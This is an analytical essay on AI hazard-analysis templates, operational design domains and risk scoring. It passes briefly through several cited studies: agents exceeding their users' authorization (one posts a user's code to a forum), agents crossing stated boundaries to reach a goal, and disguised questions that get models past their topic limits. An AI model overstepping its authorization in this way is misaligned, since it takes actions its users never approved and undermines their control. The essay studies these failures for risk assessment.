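The vector is the part of the system or its interfaces through which a hazard takes effect. Khlaaf based this field on *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016). The survey describes a machine-learning system as a pipeline that collects inputs from sensors or stored data, processes them into a digital form, runs the model, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera takes a picture, software turns it into pixels,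 the model recognizes a stop sign, and the car brakes.

Papernot and colleagues wanted to find the places where an attacker could interfere. Khlaaf uses the same idea for hazards of every kind, including accidents, and adds parts of the system's life outside the pipeline, such as maintenance. The template has 17 vectors in six groups:

| Group | Vectors |
|---|---|
| Data | What the model learns from (training data), what engineers check it on (test data), and what it receives in use (input data) |
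| Model | Source code; the trained model itself; its architecture and algorithm; its parameters and hyperparameters |
| Interface | Programming interfaces (APIs); the user interface; other input and output |
| Software infrastructure | No subdivisions |
| Physical parts and infrastructure | Cyber-physical; corporeal; sensors |
| Deployment and distribution | Maintenance; monitoring; management |

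"Cyber-physical" refers to computer-controlled machinery, and "corporeal" presumably refers to the human body, as with an implant. Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose for training, and parameters are the numbers the model learns.

Engineers can use the vector to see where they can intervene. In the skin-cancer row, the vector is the training data, so the fix is to collect more images and retrain the model. If users' blurry photographs were causing the missed cancers, the vector would be input data, and better instructions for taking the picture might be enough. A table without vectors could list both problems as "the app misses cancers", and someone might then try the wrong fix.

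In the skin-cancer row, the hazard source is model training and the vector is training data, so one field adds little to the other. The two are easier to tell apart in other cases. Suppose a model has memorized medical records, and a customer extracts them with carefully chosen questions. The hazard source is the decision to train on identifiable records, and the vector is the API. The company could remove the records and retrain the model, and filter the API's output in the meantime.

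Analysts may disagree about which vector to choose. The vehicle row lists the faulty value under the model's source code, but elsewhere in the paper Khlaaf cites this kind of error as a failure in AI infrastructure, which is a separate vector in the template. Both choices seem reasonable for a planning module that contains ordinary code and sits beside a learned model. The disagreement could matter if different teams are responsible for the two parts, because each could leave the hazard to the other.

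### Protected characteristics

The fourth context field asks whether the harm falls unequally on people with a particular attribute. Its 19 options cover five broad areas:

| Area | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Origins | Race; descent; birth; national, ethnic or social origin; language; migration status |
| Body and health | Disability; health status; genetic information; age |
| Sex, gender and family | Sex; gender identity; sexual orientation; pregnancy and maternity; marriage and civil partnership |
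| Beliefs | Religion or belief; political or other opinion |
| Social position | Class or caste; property, birth or other status |

Khlaaf cites the UN human rights office, the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. Merging lists from different legal traditions gives wide coverage but some repetition. For example, "birth" appears both alone and alongside property.

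The template now records how unevenly a harm is distributed in a separate field instead of a note beside the score, though the HRI still does not account for it. If nobody records the distribution, a good average can hide a serious problem. For example, a classifier that works well for 95% of its users may fail almost everyone in the remaining 5%.

In the skin-cancer row, "race" describes who is harmed, not what causes the misdiagnosis. The cause is the shortage of training images showing cancer on darker skin, and the published trigger correctly refers to skin tone. Race and skin tone are related, but people of the same race can have very different skin tones, so a team that treated race as the cause might balance its dataset by race and still collect mostly pictures of lighter skin. It would do better to select and test images by skin tone, then use the race field to record which communities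 are harmed if the test goes badly.

In the labeler row, gender identity shows who suffers and helps explain why reading the material is so distressing, since the material promotes violence against people who share the labeler's identity. In another row, the same column only identifies the affected group. Analysts can avoid confusion by adding a few words, such as "race: affected group" or "gender identity: target of the material".

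The vehicle row has "N/A", which is more informative than a blank because it suggests that someone considered the category. Khlaaf wants analysts to consider every category, even when they do not expect a risk. "N/A" may still be wrong here, because young children and people with a disability that affects walking may find it harder to get out of the way of an accelerating car.

Each published row has at most one characteristic, which is a problem when characteristics combine. The United Nations gives the example of a Muslim woman of African or Middle Eastern descent in Europe, whose experience of discrimination will differ from that of a Muslim man of the same descent. Error rates can also differ this way. Suppose a face recognition system makes errors on 35% of Black women and 5% of everyone else, and the test has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A row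 for race would show a 20% error rate for Black people, and a row for sex would show 20% for women, but neither would show the 35% rate for Black women. To record that rate, the analyst needs to enter both characteristics in one row.

### Assets

An asset is something of value that may be damaged. The template lists seven kinds: compute, data, tooling, AI system components and subcomponents, human resources, monetary assets and physical assets. This field comes from cybersecurity, and Khlaaf asks organizations to consider the confidentiality, privacy, integrity and availability of each asset. Without it, the table could cover injuries to the public thoroughly but omit theft of the model.

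"Data" appears in both the vector and asset lists because data can be the route to harm or the thing harmed. Data are a vector when a gap in the training images leads to a missed cancer, and an asset when someone steals patients' photographs. Khlaaf acknowledges that the lists overlap and tells analysts to interpret each item according to the field it is in.

The skin-cancer row does not follow that rule very clearly. It lists data as both vector and asset, although the images were inadequate from the start rather than stolen or damaged. "Monetary" would have been a more informative asset entry, because "data" only repeats the vector. The patient bears the main loss, but the organization's most obvious losses are compensation payments and the cost of withdrawing the product. One could still defend the "data" entry by arguing that an unrepresentative dataset lacks integrity.

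The vehicle row lists AI system components, although a crash would also damage the car, which is a physical asset. In the labeler row, "human resources" means that the employer may lose a worker, while the potential effects describe what happens to the worker. An analyst should keep the two separate, or a labeler's PTSD could be recorded as a staffing problem.

### Scores and mitigations

The **HRI** lets a team compare hazards and decide which to deal with first. Without it, nothing in the table shows that a fatal misdiagnosis is more urgent than a misspelled button. The Codex table includes a reason for its weapons score, but Khlaaf's skin-cancer row gives no reason for its 2B, so a later analyst can't tell which new fact would justify changing the score.

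The **recommended mitigations** field records the work needed to address the dangers identified in the table. Its entries become the system's safety requirements, so they have to be specific enough to check. If an entry for the mole app said only "Improve the diversity of the data," the developers could add ten photographs and claim to have met it.

The **HRI after mitigation** records how much risk the team expects to remain. Khlaaf instructs teams to recalculate it after each set of mitigations until they have eliminated all undesirable risk. Keeping this score separate from the original HRI lets readers see how much improvement the team attributes to its mitigations.

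### The missing verification field

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in 2022 that OpenAI needed to verify and monitor its mitigations to make sure they had controlled the hazards sufficiently, and the Codex table had a column for this. Khlaaf's 2023 template has no such column, and the paper does not explain why. "Monitoring" appears among the vectors, but as a part of the system through which a hazard could take effect.

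The omission weakens the last field. Suppose the mole app's developers add 5,000 images of dark skin and change the HRI from 1C to 1D. The completed template would look the same whether they had tested the new model or assumed it would work. If they retrained the model six months later, nobody could tell from the template which test to repeat.

The old column would have only partly solved this, because entries such as "red teaming" named a method but gave no pass mark, and the table had no place for the result. Khlaaf also recommends using other assurance techniques alongside the hazard analysis, so a careful team might keep its test evidence in another document, but then the table should at least refer to it.

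An organization that adopts the template can add a fourteenth field for the test, the pass mark, the result, the date and the version of the model. For the mole app, the entry might read, "We tested version 2.1 on May 4 with 500 confirmed melanomas on dark skin and 500 on light skin. To pass, the app had to miss no larger a share on dark skin than on light skin. It missed 9% on dark skin and 6% on light skin, so it failed." The HRI would stay at 1C because the app failed the test.

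## How does the operational design domain shape the table?

The five context fields come from automated driving, where engineers write down the conditions in which a vehicle should be able to drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD). A taxi company might state that its driverless cars work on city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, but not in snow. When snow starts to fall, the car has left its ODD and needs to stop safely or hand over to someone. The concept began in the car industry and has since spread to aviation and other fields, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

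### From roads and weather to users and data

Khlaaf adapted a framework that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published in 2018 for testing automated vehicles. It has six main categories:

| NHTSA category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road type, surface and curves |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits, traffic conditions |
| Objects | Signs, other road users, obstacles |
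| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles or a remote operator |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, smoke |
| Zones | School zones, construction sites |

Khlaaf kept the structure of categories and subcategories, but replaced all six categories with application, users, vector, protected characteristics and assets. She also had to work out how to use an ODD in a risk assessment, because NHTSA gave no guidance on that.

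Replacing the categories changed the list's purpose. NHTSA's categories mostly describe a vehicle's surroundings, so engineers can use them to specify where it may drive. In the AI version, application and users still describe the circumstances of use, but the vector is part of the system, and protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could be harmed. A completed row shows where a hazard arises, but not whether the system is supposed to operate there.

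The operational design domain matters for the skin-cancer row, where the trigger is someone using the classifier on non-white skin. If the manufacturer intends the product for everyone, it has to improve the classifier. If it intends the product only for light skin, it has to stop other people from relying on it, and it has also chosen to sell a medical product that excludes much of the population. The published row doesn't show which case applies, but a short statement above the table of what the product is and isn't for would.

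### Why the limits come first

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first limiting its use, because each application brings its own hazards and there are too many to cover. The scores also depend on these limits. A driverless car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so it has no single probability of crashing.

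She compares this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and there is no standard way to certify "aircraft in general". In her view, AI assessors can likewise take one intended use at a time, without waiting until someone can evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. A company that sells one model both for drafting contracts and for sorting patients by urgency would therefore fill in two tables.

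Some hazards, such as theft of the model, would appear in both. Khlaaf accepts this repetition because the source and consequences of a harm can differ between applications. A company could still describe a shared hazard once, refer to it by its ID, and score it separately for each use.

The aviation comparison works less well for misuse, because a customer can turn a contract drafter into a malware writer by typing a different request, whereas an airline can't turn a passenger jet into a helicopter. No company lists malware among its intended uses, so reviewing those uses will not uncover the problem. To find a hazard like the one in the weapons row of the Codex table, an analyst has to ask what the model can build, regardless of its intended use.

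### 36,176 combinations

Once assessors have chosen an application and a level of detail, such as the product specification or the code, Khlaaf tells them to go through every category and subcategory and consider the hazards that could arise from their interaction. She does not say how many combinations this involves, but the published lists give the answer. There are 16 human roles, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset:

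16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 36,176 combinations for one application

17 × 36,176 = 614,992 combinations for all 17 applications

At one minute per combination, a single application would take about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. All 17 would take one person about five years.

Even these figures are low, because they allow only one entry per field. If analysts can enter one protected characteristic or a pair, the 19 options become 190 and the total for one application rises to 361,760.

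Most of the combinations are useless. It is hard to imagine a hazard involving a friction reviewer, the test data, marital status and the company's computing power. Khlaaf probably did not expect anyone to write out the full set. Her instruction also allows a less demanding reading, in which analysts use the 59 items in the four lists as prompts and then think about how they might interact. That would take an afternoon, but two teams could easily identify different hazards.

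### How to shorten the list

The mole-checking app from the previous section shows how far an analyst can cut the list without guessing.

| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Start with the full lists for one application | 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 36,176 |
| Remove roles and vectors that the app does not have | 7 × 15 × 19 × 7 = 13,965 |
| Fill in the asset after finding the hazard | 7 × 15 × 19 = 1,995 |
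| Cover every pair of items instead of every set of three | 15 × 19 = 285 |

People use the app at home and no human reviews its answers, so the table can omit the nine human-in-the-loop roles. The app contains no machinery or implant, which removes two vectors. Anyone can check these facts about the design.

Removing an item because it seems irrelevant is riskier. A team in a hurry might well cross out pregnancy for a skin app, although pregnancy can darken the skin. All 19 characteristics therefore stay in the calculation.

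The asset is usually easy to fill in once the analyst knows what goes wrong, so the analyst does not have to repeat the search for each asset. Theft and sabotage are exceptions, because the natural starting point is the asset itself. A separate pass through the seven assets would cover them.

The last step borrows from software testing, where engineers often test pairs of conditions because many faults need only two conditions to coincide. Pairing each of the 19 characteristics with each of the 15 vectors takes 285 combinations, and the seven roles can be spread over these so that each role also appears with every characteristic and every vector. At a minute per combination, the work takes less than five hours. The pair "training data" and "race" is enough to suggest the published skin-cancer hazard. But the analyst could miss a problem that affects only older users with dark skin and a poor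 camera, because it involves three items.

Analysts should record whatever they cut and why. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether someone examined a combination and found it harmless or nobody looked at it.

### Can anyone write a complete ODD?

A long list of categories can still leave out the condition that causes the accident. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that this is almost inevitable with machine learning. People describe an operating domain in human terms, such as road layouts, signs and weather, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions it handles well may not match any description a person would write. Fog makes driving difficult for people, but the model's errors may have other causes. In their example, an image-recognition model labeled street art on a building as a bus.

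Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. "Pedestrians" and "bicycles" are obvious entries for any ODD, so a longer list would not necessarily have helped. Ryan and McDermid worry that a detailed human description gives engineers false confidence. They propose that engineers probe the model to find the domain in which it really works, though they are not sure how feasible this is.

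The AI template has the same weakness. An analyst who enters "race" will test the mole app on different skin tones, but the model may be failing on photographs taken under yellow light, which nothing in the five categories would suggest. Extending the lists, as Khlaaf encourages, helps only with conditions that people can think of. To find the others, the team needs to test the model itself and add any failures to the table as new hazards. AI Hazard Management, a method built around a list of known AI hazards, treats a poorly defined ODD as a hazard in its own right.

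Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters limit each other. A car's minimum turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. Experts can often give the ranges, but some of the relationships are almost impossible to define in advance. By this standard, Khlaaf supplies a taxonomy without an ontology, and the combinations multiply so quickly because nothing in the lists rules any of them out.

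Their solution is to derive the ODD from records of past operation. Each record becomes a point surrounded by a zone of similar conditions, and a new condition gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each point. The method combines the scores with the formula

total = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

so a condition that scores 0.5 against two records, and nothing against the others, gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the total passes a threshold, the condition counts as inside the ODD. Engineers set the threshold on records they have held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%.

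Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed in the ODD belonged there. But it found only 46% to 66% of the conditions that belonged, depending on the part and the threshold, because the recorded data did not cover large areas of the domain.

The researchers point out that the result maps where the data are dense, which is different from where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs often in the records would stay inside the ODD. The method also needs continuous measurements such as speed and altitude, so it can't be applied directly to categories like "human health" or "end user". A company could still use the general idea by comparing its written ODD with its logs. If a chatbot's ODD is "homework help" and a tenth of its conversations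 are about medication, the company needs to change either the ODD or the product.

### Systems without a fixed use

General-purpose assistants pose a harder problem because their makers sell them as tools with no fixed use. Khlaaf answers that the organization deploying the model has to choose a use. That is reasonable for a hospital installing a triage tool, but much less practical for the company behind a public chatbot, whose users can choose a new application with every message.

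The table also lacks roles for agents, meaning models that take actions such as sending email or changing files. All 16 roles in its "users/agents" field belong to humans. If one model asks a second to prepare a payment and a third to submit it, the table has no entry for any of them. Adding roles such as "delegating agent" and "approving agent" would be an easy fix.

The other gap is that no field records what the system is allowed to do. Suppose a bank has one assistant that drafts payments and another that sends them. Both could have the same five context entries: finance, end user, API, not applicable, monetary. A clerk can delete a bad draft, but a payment sent by mistake may be irreversible. An analyst could explain this difference under potential effects, but would have to notice it first.

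### Do models stay inside their limits?

Writing down an ODD reduces risk only if something keeps the system inside it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can keep themselves inside one. The models were given standing instructions on what to answer and what to refuse, creating 21 agents with narrow purposes, including a banking helper and a medical scheduler.

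Each agent received 50 questions on its own subject and 3,351 unrelated ones from a general-knowledge exam, in each of three languages. Another model then rewrote the unrelated questions to look relevant, for example by presenting an exam question as part of the agent's normal work. The overall score is

2AR / (A + R)

where A is the percentage of relevant questions the agent accepted and R is the average of its two refusal rates for unrelated questions. A model that refuses everything scores zero. These are some of the results in English:

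| Model | Accepted relevant questions | Refused unrelated questions | Refused disguised questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
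| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The spread between them still matters, because a company that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection even if its ODD stayed the same. A high score also doesn't rule out failure, since Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-limits coding question by disguising it further.

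One failure can also lead to others. As a human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6% of plainly unrelated questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Adding a reminder after each user message to focus on the original instructions raised the model's overall score from 54 to 95. It lowered Gemma-3 (27B)'s score from 64 to 51, because that model began to refuse most of the relevant questions too. A team that lists such a reminder as a mitigation therefore has to test it on its own model.

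These percentages can't go straight into the probability column. The unrelated questions were harmless exam questions, and a banking helper that answers one does little damage. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the developer has lost control of the agent, which is plausible, but the rate for dangerous requests could be higher or lower.

Newer tests examine agents that take actions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions and expands them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's code there. Agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3.

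The rate was almost the same whether the models reasoned with low effort (19.3%) or high effort (19.1%). Ordinary pressures in the task led to more violations than instructions planted by an attacker, at 23.5% against 17.6% in matched tasks. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, so making agents ask more questions might not reduce violations.

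The overall rate could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures, which probably makes them harder than everyday work, but they counted only the violations they had defined in advance. The limits also came from each user's request, whereas a company sets an ODD for the whole product.

Agents may overstep more often when they can't succeed otherwise. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of agents doing security work, the estimated violation rate was 13% to 66%, depending on the model, when the only path to the goal crossed a stated boundary. Clear wording can help a great deal, though. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues wrote the exact limits into each request, and three coding agents then proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns.

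A hazard table for an agent should therefore include at least one row for the agent leaving its ODD. A statement such as "The agent handles only billing questions" describes what the company wants. It becomes a mitigation only when the company has tested whether the agent stays within that limit or has blocked the other actions in software.

### An ODD for a bank's agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, use the ODD as one of four parts of a claim about an agent. The other parts are how much the agent does without a person, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Their working draft divides actions into 12 classes, from reading a file to creating further agents, largely by how hard they are to undo. This makes it possible to tell the two payment assistants apart.

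The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance for the ODD, such as mortgage origination, margin calls and complaint handling. Khlaaf's template covers nearly all of these with a single entry, "finance and economics". Each use also needs a description of its data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The list will keep growing, and in the draft, the ODD is the only one of the four parts that has to remain open.

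One of their examples is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works through an alert by itself, but an analyst approves the outcome |
| ODD | Retail alerts for two patterns: payments split up to avoid notice, and money moved on rapidly |
| Permitted actions | Read, analyze, draft, recommend |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer, file a report with a regulator |
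| Outside the claim | Sanctions evasion, terrorist financing, other jurisdictions |
| Expires | After one month, or on any material change to the model, tools, controls or alert types |

The agent has to notice when a request falls outside its ODD, and then stop, refuse or pass it to a person. Testers can check this by sending it a sanctions case. The expiry rule also fixes a problem with the Codex ratings, because OpenAI gave no point at which it had to redo them.

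Evidence of how analysts actually use the agent can override the bank's written description. If the logs show that analysts approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

Some banks have platforms on which staff build their own agents, and BNY reports that 20,000 employees are doing so. A platform like this has no fixed use, and a claim broad enough to cover it would be too vague to test. Hsu and colleagues propose a ceiling instead of an ODD for the whole platform. Software has to make certain actions and data unavailable to every agent, whatever its purpose. Each agent then gets its own claim, which lapses if anyone breaches the ceiling. This is a sensible way to handle general-purpose systems, because a bank can remove the ability to transfer money without predicting what its employees will build. It offers much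 less protection against harmful advice, because an agent needs no special permission to give it.

The draft contains no test results, so it is not yet known whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. The draft also leaves fairness to other frameworks, so a bank that used only this profile would lose the protected-characteristics field.

### Starting with what the model can do

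Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, begin at the other end. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and spaceflight that traces how an accident could unfold and estimates the likelihood and severity of the outcome. The AI version starts with three aspects of a system:

- **Capabilities:** what it can do, such as planning or persuading.
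- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows that could enable harm, such as how to exploit software.
- **Affordances:** what its connections and surroundings let it do, such as running code or using an API.

Assessors trace how each aspect could harm individuals, society or the natural world. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, because there are too few past accidents for precise figures.

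Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they sample. In what they call bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for this system and keeps everything else as it is. For example, the assessor might ask what a model could do if its knowledge of computer security were as good as it might plausibly be, with no change to its tools. The assessor then moves to the next aspect, and later looks at how different aspects might reinforce each other. Someone using Khlaaf's template could limit the analysis in a similar way by asking, for each of the 59 items, what the worst hazard is that it could plausibly produce.

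This approach can find the weapons and malware hazards that a list of intended uses would miss. It covers both harm from errors and harm from a system that works well. For example, a persuasive model might manipulate people very effectively, and a test that counted only mistakes would miss this.

Wisakanto and colleagues also warn against boundaries that are too convenient. They are writing about the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but the warning applies equally to an ODD. A company could declare its chatbot "not for medical advice" and leave out every medical hazard, even though thousands of people ask it about their symptoms. A company that defines its ODD honestly has to cover the uses it can foresee as well as those it advertises.

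An assessment that starts from capabilities still needs limits. Assessors define the scope at the beginning and judge the "highest plausible level" within it. To estimate how likely a capability is to cause harm, they also have to assume something about who will use it and for what. The authors say they chose breadth over depth, so their method would probably identify "medical misinformation" as a danger but not the shortage of training images that led one app to miss melanomas.

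The two approaches suit different organizations. The developer of a general model can't list all the model's uses, but can study its capabilities once and give the results to customers. A hospital or bank knows how it intends to use the model and can fill in a table for that use. Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar division for finance, in which a bank may cite the vendor's evaluation as evidence but must still assess the agent it has set up, with its own tools, data and permissions.

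## What do the risk scores mean, and can they be trusted?

After describing a hazard, an analyst chooses a severity number from 1 to 4 and a probability letter from A to E. Together they form the hazard risk index (HRI), which ranks the hazards and, under the Codex rules, can lead to a product being shut down. The definitions of the severity levels are rather loose. Choosing a probability is harder, because Khlaaf gives no method for it.

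### A code, not a product

Khlaaf describes the HRI as based on "the product of the probability of a hazard condition against its severity". Khlaaf and colleagues described it similarly in 2022, but they added that they often lacked the numbers, and they combined the categories in a "cross product". "Cross product" is accurate if it means a grid of every possible pair. The categories can't be multiplied in the ordinary sense because one is a number and the other is a letter, such as 2 and B.

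Turning the letters into numbers does not solve the problem, because the categories are ordinal. Category 1 is worse than category 2, but the definitions don't specify how many times worse. If A to E become 1 to 5, then 1D, 2B and 4A all multiply to 4. But under the Codex rules, 2B means stopping operations, 1D goes to upper management, and 4A needs only an ordinary review. If we number both scales the other way, with the worst category highest, the same codes come to 8, 12 and 5.

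*MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the military standard, had already warned that multiplying category numbers gives different hazards the same score and hides information needed to rank them. One of its sample grids avoids ties by numbering the cells from 1 to 20 instead, but the standard acknowledges that these numbers were assigned "somewhat arbitrarily".

Multiplying probability by severity requires a numerical probability and a severity in real units, such as dollars. A 1% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $20,000. A company can compare that figure with the cost of preventing the loss, but it can't do the same with a risk score such as 2B.

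### The Codex bands, cell by cell

The table below gives the Codex decision for each code, with the MIL-STD-882E risk level in brackets. "Review" means acceptable with management review, and "No review" means acceptable without it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Unacceptable (High) | Unacceptable (High) | **Unacceptable (Serious)** | Review (Medium) |
| **B** | Unacceptable (High) | Unacceptable (High) | Undesirable (Serious) | Review (Medium) |
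| **C** | Unacceptable (High) | Undesirable (Serious) | **Undesirable (Medium)** | No review (Low) |
| **D** | Undesirable (Serious) | **Undesirable (Medium)** | Review (Medium) | No review (Low) |
| **E** | Review (Medium) | Review (Medium) | Review (Medium) | No review (Low) |

If we match the four Codex bands to the four military levels in order, 17 of the 20 cells agree. The other three, in bold, are one band stricter for Codex.

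OpenAI's team probably carried those three cells over from an older military standard, rather than rating them higher out of extra caution about AI. The Codex bands match the first sample grid in *MIL-STD-882C* in every cell, and the wording of the decisions is similar. The current military matrix puts those three cells a level lower.

The military system and the Codex scale differ more in the decisions they attach to the bands than in the grid itself. In the military system, a sufficiently senior official can accept a High risk, whereas the Codex rule is to stop and fix an Unacceptable one. A program manager in the military system must formally accept even a Low risk, but risks scored 4C, 4D or 4E on the Codex scale need no review.

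Khlaaf's 2023 template has the grid of codes but no decision bands. She tells teams to add mitigations until they have eliminated "all undesirable risk", but doesn't list which codes count as undesirable. A team using the template should therefore write down its own bands before scoring any hazards. Otherwise it can look at the scores first and choose bands that make its hazards acceptable.

### How bad is "direct harm"?

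The severity definitions for AI put "direct harm" in category 1, alongside death. The 2022 list of losses counts emotional injury as direct harm and gives abusive content that makes someone suffer as an example. Under a literal reading, a cruel message from a chatbot is therefore as severe as a fatal accident.

The same definitions put an injury to a few people in category 3. A broken arm is both a direct harm and an injury to one person, so it fits both categories 1 and 3. Under the military rule, one qualifying consequence is enough, so a broken arm would go in category 1, and category 3 would contain hardly any injuries. Khlaaf's appendix keeps the phrase "direct harm" but omits the list that defines it, so a reader who has only the 2023 paper has to guess what the phrase covers.

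Khlaaf also changed category 2. The 2022 version included permanent partial disability, and it counted discriminatory harm only if several people were at risk of hospitalization. The 2023 version omits permanent partial disability and requires only that discrimination "may result in mental or physical harm". The loss of a hand now has no obvious category. The 2023 version also adds asset losses to every category but calls them "significant", "moderate" or "negligible" without giving dollar figures, so a startup and a bank could put the same $1 million loss in different categories.

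Two careful analysts could rate the same hazard very differently. In the published rows, for example, a labeler may develop PTSD from reading hateful material. The harm could be rated 1 (psychological injury), 2 (discrimination leading to mental harm) or 3 (injury to a few people). If the probability is C, work must stop under a rating of 1, while a 2 or 3 goes to upper management. If the probability is D, a 1 or 2 goes to upper management, and a 3 needs only an ordinary review.

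Khlaaf scored the skin-cancer hazard as 2B, although a missed melanoma can kill. Perhaps she was scoring discrimination or a delayed diagnosis. The choice between severity categories 1 and 2 makes no difference at probability B, because 1B and 2B are both Unacceptable. In the Codex bands, it changes the decision only at probability C. With a mitigation that lowered the probability to C, the app could stay on sale with upper management's approval if the hazard were category 2, but not if it were category 1.

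The military definitions refer to what a hazard "could" result in, which suggests scoring the worst outcome. But the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that scoring the worst case makes nearly everything severe, while scoring the expected case may be too optimistic. A reasonable compromise is to score the worst outcome for which the analyst can write down a realistic sequence of events. For the mole app, that outcome is a death, and the analyst can describe the events leading to it in one sentence.

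A further small problem is that Khlaaf's appendix calls categories 3 and 4 "Major" and "Minor" in one table and "Marginal" and "Negligible" in the next. This doesn't affect the codes, which use only the numbers. But a manager will probably react differently to a hazard called "major" than to one called "marginal", even though both words refer to category 3.

### Why Khlaaf left likelihood out

Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as outside the scope of her paper. Her main reason is that a model's design does not determine what it learns, so inspecting the design does not show how often the model will fail. She adds that large models fail in new and variable ways, so engineers cannot count these failures as they count those in control equipment. In her view, someone will have to develop measures for each subject area, using methods from machine learning to social science.

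This position is honest, but it leaves users without instructions for filling in a required field. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues could at least draw on their tests of Codex when assigning the letter ratings.

The one numerical example in Khlaaf's paper makes things worse because it conflicts with the Department of Defense's example table. She defines "Occasional" as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. In the military table, Occasional stops at 1 in 100, and probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 are "Probable". Her band therefore covers both C (Occasional) and B (Probable). A Critical harm with a probability of 1 in 20 would be 2C by her figures, which means asking upper management, but 2B by the military ones, which means stopping operations. Her wider band might also explain why she gave the Codex bias hazard a C in 2023 after her team had given it a B.

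The military bands vary greatly in width. Levels B and C each span a factor of ten, but D runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. A mitigation that cuts a failure rate from 9 in 10,000 to 2 in a million makes the hazard 450 times less likely but leaves it at D. Another that cuts a rate from 1.1% to 0.9% moves the hazard from B to C. A team could therefore improve its scores with little work by choosing hazards just above a boundary.

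### One in 10,000 of what?

A probability means little unless we know its unit, such as per conversation or per day. Suppose a chatbot gives bad first-aid advice that leaves someone with a lasting but minor injury, a category 3 harm, in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, that is 100 injuries a day.

| What the analyst counts | Result | Code | Codex decision |
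|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 10,000 | 3D | Ordinary management review |
| One user over a year, with 1,000 conversations | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5% | 3B | Upper management decides |
| The whole service | 100 injuries a day | 3A | Stop operations |

The garage door openers in the first section had the same problem, but it is much worse for a popular AI service because the service is used so often. Level E covers rates below 1 in a million. At a million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit produces about one event a day. If the event were a death, the code per conversation would be 1E, which the Codex rules allow after an ordinary review. Keeping deaths below one a year would require a rate under 1 in 365 million, but the scale gives that rate the same letter as 1 in 2 million.

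A patient deciding whether to use the chatbot cares about the rate per conversation or per year, while the company and its regulators need the total. An analyst should record the rate, what it counts and the expected number of uses, so that later readers can calculate the other figures.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes stating the acceptable risk as probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than a given chance of a given dollar loss in a year. Where severity is hard to measure, the limit can be a probability for a described scenario. Because the period is fixed, if the number of conversations doubles, the failure rate per conversation has to halve to stay within the limit, whereas a letter rating based on single conversations would not change.

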